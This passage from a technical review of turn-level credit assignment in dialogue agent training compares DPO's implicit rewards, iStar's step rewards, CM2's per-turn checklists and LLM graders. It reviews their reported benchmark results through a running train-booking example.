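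An implicit reward measures something different from CASPI's reward. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that a language model's probabilities can be read as estimates of future reward for each token. The derivation in *2D-DPO* (2024) implies that, for a perfectly trained model, each log ratio equals the true reward plus the change in V, the best value still obtainable. This is potential-based shaping, so an implicit reward includes the later consequences of a reply, much as an advantage does. An essential reply can still have almost no implicit reward if the reference model already gives it reliably. For example, if clerks already confirm the booking 95% of the time once the tourist agrees, training can't raise that probability above 100%, so the log ratio of that act can't exceed log(1/0.95), or about 0.05.

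Summing the terms in *2D-DPO* gives the total true reward minus V at the start of the dialogue. This starting value cancels between two dialogues only if they begin in the same situation. If one tourist's goal is much easier than the other's, DPO treats the difference in difficulty as a difference in the replies. The derivation also assumes that each action determines what comes next. This holds for tokens, because the next situation is the text with one more token, but it can fail for dialogue turns, because a tourist may change their mind after a good offer. Lang and colleagues make a similar point about the messages that people write between an agent's turns. Two versions that CASPI generates from the same logged dialogue meet both conditions, but only because their user never reacts.

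As with a reward network that uses the exponential link, one comparison pushes all the replies in a dialogue equally, and the pushes cancel only for replies that both dialogues share. If the second clerk had asked for the day in different words, training would make that equally good question less likely. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) identifies this as a cause of poor performance, since most turns in a failed trajectory can still be correct. Its method gives more weight to the turns that matter most, so that training mainly lowers the reward for the key mistakes.

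Truong and colleagues match similar situations in the two trajectories and compare the actions taken there. In the booking example, this would compare the confirmation with the premature thanks, while identical replies would cancel out. However, the method assumes that every action in the better trajectory is at least as good as its match in the worse one. If the clerk who made the booking had asked a clumsier question than the other clerk, the method would reinforce that question.

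Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train directly on implicit rewards. Their method, iStar, keeps two models. The policy produces several trajectories for one task, and a program or a judge marks the better and worse ones. A second model learns from these pairs with the trajectory-level loss. The log ratio between this model and the previous version of the policy is then the reward for each step. Liu and colleagues normalise these rewards and add them to a score for the whole trajectory:

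A(aₜ) = A_whole(τ) + α A_step(aₜ)

A useful question in a failed dialogue is still penalized for the failure, but less than the reply that lost the booking.

On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate averaged 77.4% over three runs with whole-trajectory scores alone and 86.5% with step rewards as well. In a single run of each variant, adding the step rewards to the final reward before calculating advantages gave 81.3%, token-level rewards gave 82.0%, and the full method, iStar, gave 89.1%. iStar's lead over the variant that added the rewards together first suggests that how the two signals are combined matters, as well as the quality of the step rewards.

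Liu and colleagues also tested iStar on SOTOPIA, where two models converse in a social situation and each has a private goal. GPT-4o scores how well the goals are met on a scale from 0 to 10. In hard situations with GPT-4o as the partner, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.68 when trained on whole-conversation scores and 7.16 when trained with iStar. When the model talked to itself, the scores were 7.92 and 8.06. Liu and colleagues report these gains as 48% and 14%, but they are 0.48 and 0.14 points, or about 7% and 2%. The 0.14-point gain is only slightly larger than the spread between runs, about 0.1 points for each method.

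iStar collects new trajectories throughout training, which keeps its step rewards up to date with the policy. A developer with a fixed log could still train the second model once on logged pairs and use its log ratios to weight the clerks' replies. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues did something similar in SWEET-RL when they trained a turn-scoring model on logged conversations.

For logged data, coverage is a stronger reason to keep an explicit reward. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* extends its guarantees to DPO, but notes that in a language model the last situation contains the whole preceding text. Covering that situation therefore means covering the whole trajectory, which can be exponentially harder than covering single turns. CASPI's reward network doesn't read the preceding text, so evidence about a confirmation in one dialogue applies to others with the same goal and belief state. A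 separate reward network can also use the hidden goal and later train a different dialogue system. DPO is simpler when these advantages don't matter and the log contains many pairs that start from the same request.

### Checklists and graders

A developer who has a capable language model as the judge may not need to infer turn rewards from a verdict on the whole dialogue. In *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 reads a recorded dialogue between a user and an assistant with software tools, and writes a checklist for each turn. Each item is a yes-or-no question with a condition for passing, a pointer to the evidence in the recording, and a weight. Some items depend on others. This costs about $0.10 per dialogue on average.

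A checklist for the train booking might look like this:

| Turn | Items and weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the day of travel (1.0) |
| 2 | Offers a Sunday train after nine (0.7); asks whether to book it (0.3) |
| 3 | Books for eight people (0.6); gives the reference number (0.4) |
| 4 | Closes politely (1.0) |

During training, the assistant writes new replies to the recorded user messages, and a smaller model marks the items. Yes-or-no questions leave less room for random variation than a score out of ten. Unlike CASPI, Zhang and colleagues' method treats certain items as necessary for the next user message to make sense, and ends the dialogue if the assistant fails one. For example, if the clerk never offers a train, the dialogue ends before the tourist accepts one. The smaller model also simulates any tool results missing from the recording.

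A checklist measures whether a turn did what it should, but not how much the turn mattered. The weights add up to 1 within each turn and the dialogue's score is the average over its turns, so a rude goodbye lowers the score as much as a failed booking, unless the failed booking ends the conversation early. The checklist also reflects what the recorded assistant did. If that assistant asked for the day, GPT-5 may write an item that penalizes a better reply, such as one that asks for the day and the number of travellers together.

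Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on three benchmarks of tool use:

| Training | τ²-Bench | BFCL-V4, multi-turn | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round of imitation | 18.6 | 19.4 | 56.2 |
| Further imitation of the reinforcement learning dialogues | 18.4 | 26.8 | 55.3 |
| Checklist rewards on the same dialogues | 26.8 | 36.5 | 68.2 |

The second row shows that the extra dialogues alone don't explain the gains, since checklists clearly benefited more from them than copying did.

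Zhang and colleagues had a score for every turn but trained the final model on the average score for each dialogue. Crediting single steps made the model learn faster at first, but training then collapsed. Crediting turns caused the same problem to a lesser extent. They think the judge's mistakes affect training more often when rewards are finer, while averaging over a dialogue cancels some of them.

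Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model*, also found no benefit from a simple turn-level signal. A language model played the user and the tools, and graded each turn as −1, 0 or 1. Trained with these grades, Qwen3-4B scored 33.00 on multi-turn tasks, compared with 35.62 when every turn was credited using a single grade for the whole sequence. The untrained model scored 32.12. On two sets of single-turn tasks, the two methods' scores differed by less than a point.

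The researchers call their turn-level method "naïve" because the credit doesn't average to zero, and they leave a better version to future work. The formula turns grades of 1, 0 and −1 into credits of 1, 0.5 and −1. Replies that are only partly relevant or marginally helpful get a grade of 0, so a clerk who took a needless detour could still get positive credit for it. The turn grades also replaced the whole-sequence grade, whereas iStar adds its step rewards to a whole-sequence grade. The 95% interval for the score of 35.62 runs from 32.4 to 39.0, and the researchers trained each version only once. The result is a reason to be careful with turn-level credit, but it's too uncertain to show that whole-sequence credit is better in general.

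Even a careful grader only estimates what a reply contributed. Zhang's survey of credit assignment classes judges, reward models and log ratios as proxies until someone checks them against what happens when the system replies differently. Sometimes it is impossible to tell from a log even whether a reply helped or hurt. Suppose clerks double-check the day exactly when their screen shows a warning, the log doesn't record the warnings, and every booking succeeds. The double-checks may have saved the flagged bookings, or they may have put them at risk and the bookings succeeded by luck. Both explanations fit the log, so a grader that reads the transcript can only guess which is right.

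A grader can score the clerks' existing replies using only a fixed log, and those scores could weight imitation just as CASPI's rewards do. This is attractive when experts can say what each turn should achieve, but pairwise comparisons are more useful when people recognise a better conversation and can't say how much each part matters. Developers of graders often set these weights by hand. In *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues*, for example, coherence and relevance each make up 30% of an utterance's score, naturalness 25% and avoiding repetition 15%.

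A preference model could learn such weights from comparisons. A grader would mark whether each reply asks for a missing detail, makes a suitable offer, completes a booking or closes politely, and the model would learn one weight for each of these four behaviours. Because it would learn only four weights instead of those of a whole network, a few hundred human comparisons might be enough, provided the dialogues vary in all four behaviours.
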